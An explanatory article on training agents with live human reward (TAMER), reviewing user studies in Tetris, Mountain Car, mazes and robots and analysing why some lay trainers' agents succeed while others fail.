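# Why some non-experts train agents well with live reward and others fail

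## How does a person teach an agent by pressing reward keys?

In interactive shaping, a person teaches a computer program or robot by reacting to what it does. The person watches it act and signals approval or disapproval, usually with two keys on a keyboard, and the program changes its behaviour to earn more approval. The name comes from research on animal learning, where shaping means rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to what the trainer wants. The program or robot is called an *agent*. It repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and its rule for choosing is its *policy*. The person is the *trainer*, and the signals are *live reward*, which includes disapproval as well as approval.

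Trainers need little skill to use this method. Programming an agent takes technical skill, and demonstrating a task requires being able to do it, but many people who can't fly a remote-control helicopter can tell whether one is flying well. Researchers therefore intended the method from the start for *lay trainers*, people without expertise in machine learning or in how the agent works. Since 2008, they have run user studies in which many people each train a copy of the same agent. Some copies learn to play well, and others learn almost nothing.

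Much of this work uses TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone (2008), two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced it in *TAMER* and tested it on the video game Tetris.

### From the trainer's chair

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares drop one at a time into a grid, here ten columns wide and twenty rows high. The program draws each piece at random from seven shapes. A row without gaps disappears, and everything above it moves down. The game ends when the pile reaches the top, so a player who clears many rows, or "lines", also plays for longer. The agent picks each piece's final resting place from a list of legal ones, rather than steering the piece as it falls like a human player. Each choice counts as one action.

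In Tetris, the agent places every piece, and the trainer judges each placement while the next piece is falling. In the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers heard or read instructions but were told nothing about how the agent measured the board or how it learned. The Tetris instructions assigned "p" to positive reward and "n" to negative. Trainers could press a key several times to strengthen the signal, or press nothing and let a move pass without comment. People without a computing background practised for about ten minutes, received some advice, practised again for as long as they liked, and then trained the agent for about a quarter of an hour.

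Later studies kept this arrangement with small changes. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues capped the signal's strength, so each placement received a whole number between −4 and 4. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues made the screen flash blue for positive reward and red for negative, to show trainers that the signal had registered.

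The trainer knows that the aim in Tetris is to clear as many lines as possible. The number of lines cleared is an *environmental reward*, a score that the task itself computes. TAMER gives the agent no access to this score, so the agent learns to play in whatever way the trainer approves of. A trainer with a mistaken idea of good Tetris will therefore teach the mistake.

### What a keypress changes

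The agent has a *reward model*, which learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give for a particular action in a particular situation. The early TAMER agents used a linear model, which describes each possible action by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. In Tetris, the features record how a placement would change the board, including the column heights, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). All weights start at zero, so every placement initially has the same predicted reward and the agent chooses among them at random.

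From there the agent runs through the same loop at every time step:

1. It reads the keys and adds up the reward *h* that has come in since the last time step.
2. If *h* is not zero, it computes an error: *h* minus the reward that the model predicted for the action under judgement.
3. It updates the model. Each weight changes by the step size (a small constant) times the error times the matching feature.
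4. It looks at the new situation, predicts the reward for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

When *h* is zero, the agent skips the error calculation and the update and goes straight to choosing an action. The trainer may have pressed no key because they were looking away or because the agent already plays well enough, and in either case it would be wrong for the agent to learn that the action is worth zero.

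A model has two features, a step size of 0.1 and weights that start at (0, 0). The agent performs an action with features (1, 0.5), and the trainer presses the positive key once. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1. The weights change by 0.1 × 1 × (1, 0.5) = (0.1, 0.05), which brings them to (0.1, 0.05). Next the agent performs an action with features (1, −0.5), and the trainer presses the negative key. The prediction was 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.075, so the error is −1 − 0.075 = −1.075. The weights change by 0.1 × (−1.075) × (1, −0.5) = (−0.1075, 0.05375), which brings them to (−0.0075, 0.10375).

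With these weights the model predicts about 0.044 for the approved action and −0.059 for the other one, so the agent now prefers the approved action. The prediction for the approved action was 0.125 before the negative press, and criticism of the other action lowered it because the two share a feature. An action with features (1, 1), which the agent has never tried, now has a prediction of about 0.096, higher than either. The method is quick because each press also changes the predictions for untried actions. A Tetris board has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations, and a person can comment on only a few hundred. For the same reason, a careless press damages predictions well beyond the move that prompted it.

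The predictions are far from the trainer's actual signals of +1 and −1, but only their order matters, because the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. The real agents adjusted their predictions even more slowly than the one in this example. Knox and Stone recommend a step size of 0.01 or less.

A TAMER agent uses *greedy action selection*, meaning it always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Learners usually also have to try actions whose value they don't know, or they can get stuck, but in TAMER the trainer's feedback produces this variety. Repeated negative reward pushes the prediction for a bad action below that of some alternative, and the agent switches. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their tasks, but noted that it fails where there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about. Later versions changed the model more than the loop. *Deep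 TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), for instance, replaced the linear model with a deep neural network.

### Why the agent looks no further than the next keypress

TAMER resembles reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical reward, but it departs from it on one central point. A reinforcement-learning agent ordinarily tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of all the reward still to come:

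r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. Engineers rarely set it below 0.9 when the reward comes from a programmed score. TAMER sets it to 0, so only the reward for the present action counts.

A trainer's key press can already account for an action's long-term consequences, as far as the trainer can foresee them. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) illustrate this with checkers in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*. A programmed score might stay at zero until someone wins, so the agent has to work out which of its many moves led to the result. A human trainer who sees a move that will lose the game in ten turns can object at once, even though no piece has been captured. If key presses reflect this foresight, the agent can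 treat each one as a label on an action and learn to predict the labels, which is much easier than estimating a long sum of future rewards. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classifies TAMER as reward replacement, meaning that the agent learns from predicted human reward instead of the task's own.

This was a conjecture in 2009. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested it on reward models from 19 people who had each trained an agent on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to reach a hilltop. A new agent learned from each model for 4,000 attempts at a range of discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, where all future reward counts in full, the car never reached the goal under any of the 19 models. With γ = 0.99, it never reached the goal under 18 of them. This happened because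 people tend to give more positive than negative reward. An agent that adds up future reward can collect it forever by driving in circles, whereas reaching the goal ends the attempt and the reward.

Those 19 people had trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to suit. Knox and Stone therefore ran a further experiment, in which new trainers taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze while it learned with the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as γ rose. However, when the robot's task continued after each arrival at the goal, with later reward still counting, an agent with γ = 0.99 learned well. The circling problem also does not obviously transfer to Tetris, where the end of the game is a failure and the aim is to keep playing.

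Because the agent ignores the future, its reward model can store which action is good in which situation, but not a goal for the agent to reach in its own way. The trainer therefore has to guide the agent's individual actions, which Knox and Stone call micromanagement. Each of these judgements has to be right, which is one reason to expect the trainer's skill to matter so much.

### Which action was the press about?

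Tetris makes it easy to match reward to the action it was meant for. The agents in these studies placed less than one piece per second, so trainers had time to judge each placement before the next piece landed. The agents credited all the reward they received in that interval to the previous placement.

In Mountain Car, a car starts near the bottom of a valley between two steep hills and has to reach a marker at the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gather momentum. At each time step, the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. The score is −1 per time step, so the fastest route scores highest. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the car reaches the marker. Trainers in the 2009 study taught three agents in succession, for twenty episodes each. Before training, those who received their instructions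 by email drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of what fast driving looked like.

A new action came about every 150 milliseconds. Nobody can see an action, judge it and press a key in that time, and by the moment the signal arrives the car has done something else. Deciding which recent actions a delayed press was about is the problem of *credit assignment*. Knox and Stone solve it with probabilities. Suppose the press arrives at time 0, and count time backwards from there. Let *f* be the probability density of the trainer's delay, a curve showing how likely each reaction time is. A time step that began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago then receives this credit:

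cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

A step's credit is the probability that the person aimed the key press at that step. The credits of all recent steps add up to 1. The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds up the results, and performs its usual update on the sum.

For Mountain Car, they assumed that the delay was always between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. The lower limit comes from psychology experiments on how fast people respond to what they see. If a press arrives just as a time step ends, that step receives no credit, the one before it receives 0.25 of the credit, and the two before that receive 0.375 each. If the car switched from accelerating left to accelerating right 0.3 seconds before the press, and a quick trainer meant to approve of the switch, three quarters of the credit would go to accelerating left.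 Such errors should partly cancel out over many presses, but a trainer who habitually takes a full second to react never credits the intended action.

### Two ways of scoring a trainer

The simplest way to measure how well someone has taught an agent is to record its results during the session. Knox and Stone did this in their first studies, counting lines cleared in each of ten Tetris games or time steps to the hilltop in each Mountain Car episode. These scores include the agent's early mistakes, so they are the right measure for a robot that wears out or breaks things while it learns. They are a poor measure of what the agent has learned by the end, partly because luck plays a large role. Most of the nine Tetris trainers in Knox and Stone's first study stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not improve the agent further. The best game of the study, with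 809 lines, visibly raised the group's average for game nine, when most of the agents had stopped changing.

A *frozen-policy test* measures what an agent has learned, separately from how it scored during training. The researcher stops the agent's learning, has it act greedily on its reward model, and averages its score over many games without trainer feedback. Knox and colleagues saved each trainer's reward model every 80 time steps during training and ran each saved version through 20 games. Li and colleagues did the same every 200 time steps. A series of these tests also shows when an agent improved and whether it later got worse. The tests also allow comparisons between agents that training scores would distort. In one experiment by Knox and colleagues, some agents were designed to choose worse moves when the trainer gave less feedback, which would have lowered their training scores regardless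 of what they had learned.

Even a frozen policy's performance depends on both the trainer and the algorithm. The 2008 Tetris agent described the board with 22 features, while the agents in the 2012 and 2013 studies used 46. Knox and Stone improved the agent for a 2010 conference demonstration and informally estimated, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, that its final scores were five to ten times those of the original. An average of 60 lines may therefore be a good result in one study and a poor one in another, so trainers can be compared fairly only if they taught the same version of the agent.

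## How far apart were agents taught by different people?

The first TAMER results were group averages, which make it hard to see how much individual trainers differed. In the Tetris part of their 2009 study, Knox and Stone had nine people each train two agents for practice and then a third, and reported results only for the third. These agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. Algorithms trained on the game's own score learned much more slowly. The closest rival Knox and Stone found, a version of RRL-KBR, cleared about 42 lines in its third game but had lost the skill by its fifth. The strongest methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, after thousands of games.

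The nine agents averaged 65.89 lines, or 593 in total. That total could come from nine agents clearing about 66 lines each, or from one clearing 500 and eight clearing about a dozen each. Knox and Stone plotted curves for the whole group and for trainers with and without a technical background, but gave no individual scores. The 809-line game alone added about 90 lines to the nine trainers' average for game nine, more than the group's entire average in game three. The 2009 Tetris data are good evidence that people can teach this agent quickly, but we can learn very little from them about how those people differed.

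### Sorting nineteen trainers into best and worst

The Mountain Car part of the study comes closer to comparing trainers. Nineteen people each trained three agents. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and combined the results of the second and third. They compared these results with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from the task's own score. They tuned "Sarsa-3" for the best total score over the first three episodes and "Sarsa-20" for the best total over all twenty, adjusting one setting at a time through fifty or more rounds.

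On average, the human-trained agents beat Sarsa-3 throughout and Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which they were about level with Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone also plotted the results for the five best and five worst trainers separately. Agents taught by the best five beat both versions of Sarsa throughout, and agents taught by the worst five did only somewhat worse than the well-tuned Sarsa-20.

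Knox and Stone picked the five best and five worst trainers by their scores over all three runs, and those two curves come from the same runs. Sorting people by their results and comparing the top with the bottom produces a gap whatever caused the differences, so the gap between the curves can't by itself show how much trainers differ in skill.

Suppose that all 19 trainers are equally good, and that their average scores differ only by luck and follow a bell curve. On average, the highest of the 19 scores would be 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, and the next four would be 1.38, 1.10, 0.89 and 0.71 above it. The top five would therefore average 1.18 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom five 1.18 below it, so luck alone would produce an expected gap of about 2.4 standard deviations between the two groups.

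In any bell-shaped set of 19 scores, the best five and worst five differ by roughly the same number of standard deviations whether skill or luck produced the scores, so that gap alone isn't evidence for either. Telling them apart requires comparing the standard deviation with how much luck affects a single run. If luck were the only source of difference, averaging three independent runs would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of √3, and the best and worst groups would differ by about 1.4 standard deviations of single-run scores. A clearly larger gap would point to lasting differences between trainers. Knox and Stone did not report how much one person's runs varied, so readers can't make this comparison. The error bars on the two curves don't help, because they were calculated as if each group of five had been chosen in advance.

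Luck could easily have affected the scores. The car's exact starting point varied randomly between episodes, and in the first episodes, which counted towards the scores, a few keypresses could change what the agent tried next.

### What repeated runs would show

Repeated runs can separate lasting differences from luck. Write the score of trainer *i* in run *j* as

yᵢⱼ = mⱼ + tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where mⱼ is the group's average in that run, which absorbs the general benefit of practice, tᵢ is the part that stays with the trainer from run to run, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of that particular run. The share of the variation that belongs to trainers is then

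ρ = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

If luck in one run is independent of luck in the next, ρ is also the correlation between trainers' scores in any two runs. A trainer's score in one run barely helps predict their score in another when ρ is near 0, but predicts it closely when ρ is near 1.

A researcher can use the same data to compare the best and worst groups fairly by choosing the groups from runs one and two, then comparing them only on run three. The gap on run three should be 2ρ/(1 + ρ) times the original gap. If the groups differ by 60 time steps in the first two runs, a gap of about 40 steps should remain in the third when ρ is 0.5, and no gap should remain when ρ is 0.

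Knox and Stone had three runs from each of their 19 trainers, which is enough for both calculations, but they published only combined curves. Even a high ρ could have causes other than talent. Someone who misunderstands how the car gains momentum will teach the same mistake three times, and someone who is tired that afternoon may do badly in all three runs. Holding the runs on different days would keep one tired afternoon from affecting all three, but a misunderstanding would persist until someone corrected it.

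Preparation can also shift a whole group's results. In a pilot study reported in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 undergraduates from an introductory computer science course train agents, and 13 finished the Mountain Car task. Their agents scored worse during training than the 2009 trainers' agents. The researchers noted that they had prepared the 2009 trainers more thoroughly and had announced high scores to encourage competition among them. The pilot also used a different learning method, which predicted reward from the most similar past examples, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results of the 19 trainers in 2009 probably show how much people differ after good preparation, and a less prepared group might have varied more.

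### The feedback-frequency experiment

The most informative Tetris data come from an experiment with a different purpose. Knox and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could draw more feedback from its trainer by playing worse whenever the feedback dried up. They recruited undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin and assigned them at random to three conditions:

- **Greedy** (19 people). The agent chose its placements greedily, as TAMER agents normally do.
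- **Reactive non-greedy** (30 people). The agent tended to choose worse placements when its own trainer had recently given less feedback.
- **Yoked non-greedy** (30 people). The agent also chose worse placements at times, but according to the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive condition. Its own trainer's silence had no effect.

The yoked condition separated two possible influences on trainers: seeing bad moves at all, and seeing bad moves caused by their own silence.

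The agents measured recent feedback with two running totals, both starting at zero. After every placement, the program multiplied each total by 0.2. It then added 1 to the second total, and added 1 to the first only if the trainer had responded. The feedback frequency was the first total divided by the second. A trainer who has responded to every placement for a while has a frequency of 1. One placement without a response cuts this to 0.2, and a second cuts it to 0.04. A single response then raises it to about 0.8. The agent therefore reacted almost entirely to whether the trainer had responded to the last placement.

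The two non-greedy agents ranked all legal placements by predicted reward and picked out five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the middle one and the worst. They then chose one of the five at random, with bad placements becoming more likely as the frequency fell. Knox and colleagues expected the reactive condition to produce the most feedback and therefore the best agents, because more feedback means more examples to learn from.

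All agents played greedily in the frozen-policy tests, each averaged over 20 games. Agents trained in the greedy condition still performed better than both the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked agents (p = 0.024), and these two non-greedy groups did not differ significantly from each other. Across the full set of trainers, the manipulation led to worse agents and did not measurably increase feedback, since the three groups of trainers did not differ significantly in how often they gave it.

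Knox and colleagues repeated the analysis with successful trainers only. Deliberately choosing a lower-ranked move makes an agent visibly worse only if its top-ranked moves are any good, and many agents never reached that point. The researchers kept people whose agents had cleared more than 10 lines on average in several tests, and used data from the third test onwards. If one member of a matched pair fell short, they removed the other as well. The numbers fell sharply:

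| Condition | Enrolled | Removed for giving too little feedback | Removed for training too briefly | Left in the analysis of successful trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Reactive non-greedy | 30 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Yoked non-greedy | 30 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Among these 36 people, trainers in the reactive condition gave feedback most often, but the difference from the greedy condition was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues conclude that trainers give more feedback when their silence makes the agent misbehave. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of 10 people with 16, in a sample selected partly by outcome. The 36 trainers' agents no longer differed significantly in performance by condition, but the researchers rightly put little weight on this because they had removed the poor performers themselves.

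Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the harm in the full sample. Greedy agents mostly make moves that they predict to be good, so the trainer's comments help them tell the best few placements apart. Non-greedy agents often choose mediocre or terrible placements and gather comments on those instead. Because a linear model has limited capacity, fitting it to bad moves can make it less accurate about good ones. Alternatively, the trainers may have grown frustrated and given worse feedback. To decide between these explanations, Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the moves as they were, replacing every trainer's comments with those of one fixed scoring rule, and retraining the agents. If the non-greedy agents still did worse, the moves would be the cause. They did not report doing this test.

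### Two peaks in the Tetris scores

The best evidence of how far apart the agents were is in a footnote of that study. In the ninth test, after 720 placements of training, 23 of the 79 agents cleared between 0 and 1 lines per game and 47 cleared more than 100. Only 2 cleared between 5 and 20, and the other 7 fell outside these ranges. Most agents either played well or had learned almost nothing, so an average over the group describes very few of them.

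Luck in the test games can't explain a gap this large, so the two groups of agents must have learned different things. Tetris scores vary widely from game to game. If every piece carries a similar small risk of ending the game, the standard deviation of a single game's score should be about as large as the agent's average, and the mean of 20 games then has a typical error of about 22 percent. An agent that really averages 100 lines might score 70 or 130 in the test, but not 1.

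The 79 agents come from all three conditions, and the conditions themselves changed performance, so the result doesn't show that 29 percent of people are unable to teach a Tetris agent. Sixty of the 79 people were training agents that made deliberately bad moves. Of the 19 people who trained an ordinary greedy agent, 16 remained after every exclusion, which suggests a failure rate well below 29 percent. The other two groups shrank far more, though partly because the researchers removed people in matched pairs, so one weak trainer could lead to the removal of two people. Knox and colleagues did not break down the ninth test by condition. With 19 people in the greedy group, even a full breakdown would give only a rough failure rate for normal TAMER training.

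The count of 79 also includes nine people the researchers left out of their main comparison for giving too little feedback. An agent that receives almost no feedback keeps placing pieces more or less at random and clears almost no lines. If all nine belong to the bottom group, 14 of the other 70 trainers, or 20 percent, also failed. The nine differed from the others in engagement, which doesn't show how well they judged Tetris moves.

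Luck during training could also explain some of the differences. Each agent made its first moves at random and received its own sequence of pieces, and each person trained only one recorded agent after a short practice period. If the same 79 people had each trained a second agent, some of the 23 who failed might have succeeded. Testing a frozen policy can't show whether its trainer would get the same result again. The two peaks are therefore strong evidence that outcomes differ enormously, but weaker evidence that the trainers themselves differ that much.

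### People teaching physical robots

A physical robot acts slowly, so a training session contains far fewer actions than one in Tetris. Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, taught a small humanoid robot, Nao, to sort objects into two cups. The robot paused after each action so the trainer could reward or punish it, and in some sessions the trainer could also point out which object or area to deal with next. This guidance cut the average training time for the harder version of the task from 55 minutes to 31. However, one of the researchers did all the training, following a fixed routine, with three sessions per condition. The study can therefore show how guidance affects training by a skilled and consistent trainer, but not how much results vary between trainers.

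In a later, larger study, *A Practical Comparison of Three Robot Learning from Demonstration Algorithm*, Suay, Toris and Chernova (2012) asked 31 people to teach a Nao robot to clear small crawling toys off a table, using three methods for ten minutes each. Six of them described themselves as expert roboticists. In the reward-based method, the robot could pick up a toy, sweep it closer or wait, and people clicked to approve or disapprove while it worked.

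With this method, nobody taught the robot the correct action in more than about 22 percent of situations. The software divided the camera's view into 100 cells, which made 300 combinations of cell and action, and feedback on one cell taught the robot nothing about the others. In TAMER's Tetris, by contrast, one keypress changes the predictions for many untried moves. A pick-up took about nine seconds and a sweep about five, so ten minutes allowed roughly 67 pick-ups or 120 sweeps. When a task is this hard to finish in the time allowed, good and bad trainers all score near the bottom, which shrinks the measured differences between them. The researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, could teach the task in ten minutes, so the narrow spread among the participants does not mean that all trainers are equally good. The participants also judged their own success poorly, since their satisfaction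 with the robot had a correlation of only 0.16 with its accuracy.

Researchers at Bielefeld University in Germany have studied ratings that are not given live. In their first study, 26 people aged 19 to 70 taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The robot began with a demonstrated movement that sent the ball too far and then tried 80 variations. The person rated each attempt from one to five stars after it ended, and after every ten attempts the software shifted the movement towards the better-rated ones. The trainers had time to think, and each rating belonged to the attempt just finished, so reaction speed and credit assignment played no part. The results reflect how people judge a movement and do not measure how well they can press keys while an agent keeps moving.

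Seventeen of the 26 sessions succeeded. In six, the robot narrowed its search too early, and three failed outright. The researchers also ran 15 sessions in which cameras measured the distance between ball and cup and supplied the ratings in place of a person, a useful comparison that the TAMER experiments lacked. Two of these sessions failed. The cameras applied the same rule every time, so differences between trainers can't have caused those two failures. Two in 15 is close to the three in 26 that failed with human ratings, and the researchers found no significant difference in performance between people and cameras.

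The trainers' own accounts still suggest that how people rated affected the results. All 15 people who said they had rated the distance between ball and cup succeeded. For all four who said they had rated each attempt against the previous one, the robot narrowed its search too early. The software compared the ratings of ten attempts with one another, so three stars had to mean the same thing throughout a batch. When those four people rated against the previous attempt, the meaning of three stars kept changing. The trainers described their methods only after the session, and four is a small number, but the pattern suggests that some failures happen because people judge in a reasonable way that doesn't suit the algorithm.

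Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues tested a way round this problem in a follow-up, *Interactive Robot Task Learning*. They randomly assigned 30 people either to give stars, as before, or to watch two attempts and choose the better one. Each kind of feedback went to a learning algorithm designed for it. The robots learned faster from the choices, although the two groups rated the experience about equally. Because the algorithms also differed, the researchers ran both again with camera measurements in place of people, and concluded that the difference in learning came from the human teaching.

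## How can small differences in feedback make one agent succeed and another fail?

A trainer's feedback changes the agent's policy, and the policy determines which situations the trainer judges next. Two trainers whose feedback differs only slightly in the first minutes can therefore end up judging very different behaviour. This loop may partly explain why most Tetris agents in the feedback-frequency experiment either played well or learned almost nothing.

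The trainer of a weak agent mostly judges placements on crowded boards, where every option may be poor, while the trainer of a strong agent compares decent placements on low boards. The Tetris grid has 200 cells and each piece fills four, so an agent that clears no lines loses within 50 placements. Its trainer watches at least 14 games over the 720 placements before the ninth test. Each cleared line removes ten cells, so an agent needs at least 250 placements to clear 100 lines. If it clears that many every game, its trainer sees fewer than three full games in the same period.

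Some of this follows directly from how TAMER works, because feedback changes the agent's predictions, the predictions determine its move, and the move determines the next board. Knox and colleagues also got worse agents when they deliberately made them choose bad moves during training, which is evidence that an agent's behaviour during training affects what it learns. It remains a conjecture that the loop turns small early differences into two separate peaks. The same peaks could appear if some trainers misunderstood Tetris from the start and taught it badly throughout.

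A simple test would be to replace the trainers with one fixed scoring rule and train many agents with different random pieces and first moves. If the scores still had two peaks, the loop could produce them without any difference between trainers. Knox and colleagues reported no such test.

### Why a greedy agent needs punishment

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same situation and can take either a good action or a bad one. It keeps a separate reward prediction for each action, both starting at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The agent tries the bad action first, and the trainer presses the positive key, perhaps by mistake or because the action looked acceptable at that stage. The prediction for the bad action rises to 0.1 while the prediction for the good action stays at 0, so a greedy agent now takes the bad action every time.

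If the trainer notices the problem and stops praising the action, nothing changes, because TAMER skips the update when no reward arrives. Some versions count silence as a reward of zero, but then the prediction shrinks towards zero without dropping below it, so the agent still prefers the bad action. Weaker praise doesn't help either, unless the agent already predicts more reward for some other action.

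A single punishment is enough here. The error is −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, so the prediction falls by 0.11 to −0.01, and the agent tries the good action next. After five positive presses, the prediction would have been 0.41, and the trainer would have needed four punishments to undo it. Seven in a row are always enough in this example, because single positive presses can never raise the prediction above 1. A trainer who punishes therefore frees the agent within a few presses, but one who shows disapproval by staying silent may never free it.

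Mistaken punishment causes a different problem: the agent stops taking the good action, so the trainer can't correct the mistake directly. If the trainer wrongly punishes the good action on its first appearance, its prediction falls to −0.1 and the agent turns to the bad action. One positive press then raises the bad action's prediction to 0.1, and the trainer has to punish the bad action twice to bring the good one back.

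Real Tetris agents are less likely to get stuck like this. Their actions share features, and each new piece and board changes which placement has the highest prediction. The agent's rule for choosing moves still doesn't change while the trainer is silent, but it can produce better moves on some boards than on others.

Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative reward given by 27 people who had trained an ordinary greedy Tetris agent and by the 19 Mountain Car trainers. Of these 46 people, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the 27 Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game, and many of those averaged less than one, but their trainers still gave more positive than negative reward.

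That is a failure rate of 30 percent without any deliberately bad moves, compared with at most 3 of 19 in the greedy group of the feedback-frequency experiment. The normal TAMER agent therefore fails fairly often too. Too little punishment may have contributed, but the totals don't show whether it did, since the successful trainers also gave mostly positive feedback. In the example above, the outcome depends on whether the trainer punishes the particular action that the agent needs to abandon.

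### When the keypress comes too late

In Mountain Car, well-meant feedback can go wrong in another way. Knox and Stone's agent for the task credits a press only to actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

If a trainer reacts after 0.8 seconds, the action they meant falls outside that window and gets no credit. All the credit goes to actions the agent took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds later. For example, the trainer might approve of the car accelerating left to gain height on the left-hand hill. If the agent switches to accelerating right 0.15 seconds later, the car has been accelerating right for 0.65 seconds when the press arrives, so the agent gives all the praise to accelerating right.

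How much this matters depends on how long the agent sticks with one action. If it holds each action for *L* seconds, with *L* at least 0.6, and the trainer responds to a random moment within that period, the average share of credit that reaches the intended action is

- 1 − 0.1/*L* for a trainer who reacts after 0.4 seconds
- 1 − 0.4/*L* for a trainer who reacts after 0.8 seconds

When the agent holds each action for four seconds, the quick trainer's share is 97.5 percent and the slow trainer's is 90 percent, so the slow trainer loses little. When the agent changes action every second, the shares fall to 90 and 60 percent. Late presses should do the most harm at the start of training, because a new agent makes the same prediction for every action and switches between them at random. A quick trainer may soon have an agent that drives steadily, which makes timing matter less. A slow trainer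 may still be teaching an erratic one.

The calculation shows that late feedback can make one agent fail where another succeeds, but not that it separated the good trainers from the bad in 2009. Knox and Stone applied the same window to everyone, and telling whether the weaker trainers were slower would require reaction-time tests.

### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied untrained people teaching a simulated robot and questioned earlier work's assumption that reward from a person is compatible with the reward signal that reinforcement learning normally uses. One difference is that people tend to give more positive than negative reward, which is known as *reward positivity*. Knox and Stone cite a later study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people gave mostly positive signals even in the first quarter of training, when agents usually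 perform worst. Over whole sessions, 69.8 percent of signals were positive.

TAMER can learn despite this surplus of positive reward, but an agent that adds up future reward may collect more by circling than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits problem*. Whether it arises depends on the discount factor and on how consistently the trainer punishes.

Picture a robot in a corridor, one cell from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and +5 for the final step onto it. The robot can finish now and collect 5, or step back and forth for ever. With a discount factor of γ, going back and forth is worth

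*b* + γ + γ²*b* + γ³ + … = (*b* + γ) / (1 − γ²)

where *b* is the reward for a step back. A strict trainer punishes every step back, so *b* is −1. A lenient trainer punishes only half of them. If the agent counts silence as zero, as it did in Knox and Stone's grid experiments, *b* then averages −0.5.

| Discount factor γ | Back and forth, strict trainer | Back and forth, lenient trainer | Finishing now |
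|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.99 | −0.5 | 24.6 | 5 |
| 1 | never above 0 | grows without limit | 5 |

When the discount factor γ is 0.9 or below, both trainers' robots finish the task. At 0.99, the strict trainer's robot still finishes, but the lenient trainer's never does. The trainers agree about which steps are good and differ only in how often they let a bad step pass.

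### Testing the problem in a maze

The Mountain Car agents that never reached the goal at γ = 1 behaved as this argument predicts. Under all 19 reward models, they collected more predicted human reward per episode than agents with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each was going in circles.

Knox and Stone then ran live experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves and each move lasted about 0.8 seconds. The agent had a map of the maze and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move. Its actions were therefore almost optimal for the reward it had learned, so Knox and Stone could attribute differences between groups to the agent's objective.

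In the first experiment, training stopped after the robot completed five trips or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned ten people to each of five discount factors (γ). After they removed unusable sessions, including those with almost no feedback, 42 people remained. Robots with γ = 0 completed all five trips significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant.

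Within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than every robot that did. Failure probably didn't cause the extra praise, since people would be expected to punish a wandering robot more. Some trainers adapted by punishing more. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person in the 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total, so with γ = 1 those robots could have collected unlimited reward by circling forever.

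That maze was an *episodic* task, in which each arrival ended the episode. The second experiment made it a *continuing* task, in which the robot returned to the start after each arrival and could earn more praise. If the corridor above is three steps long, a full trip earns 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, or about 2.3 per step, whereas going back and forth earns the lenient trainer's robot only 0.25 per step.

Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with the continuing version and kept 107 of 125 participants. Success was now similar for every γ below 1, and highest at 0.99. More praise was also no longer a bad sign, and with γ at 0.9 or below, robots that received more praise relative to punishment did significantly better. A trainer who gave a lot of praise could therefore fail or succeed depending on whether the software treated an arrival as the end.

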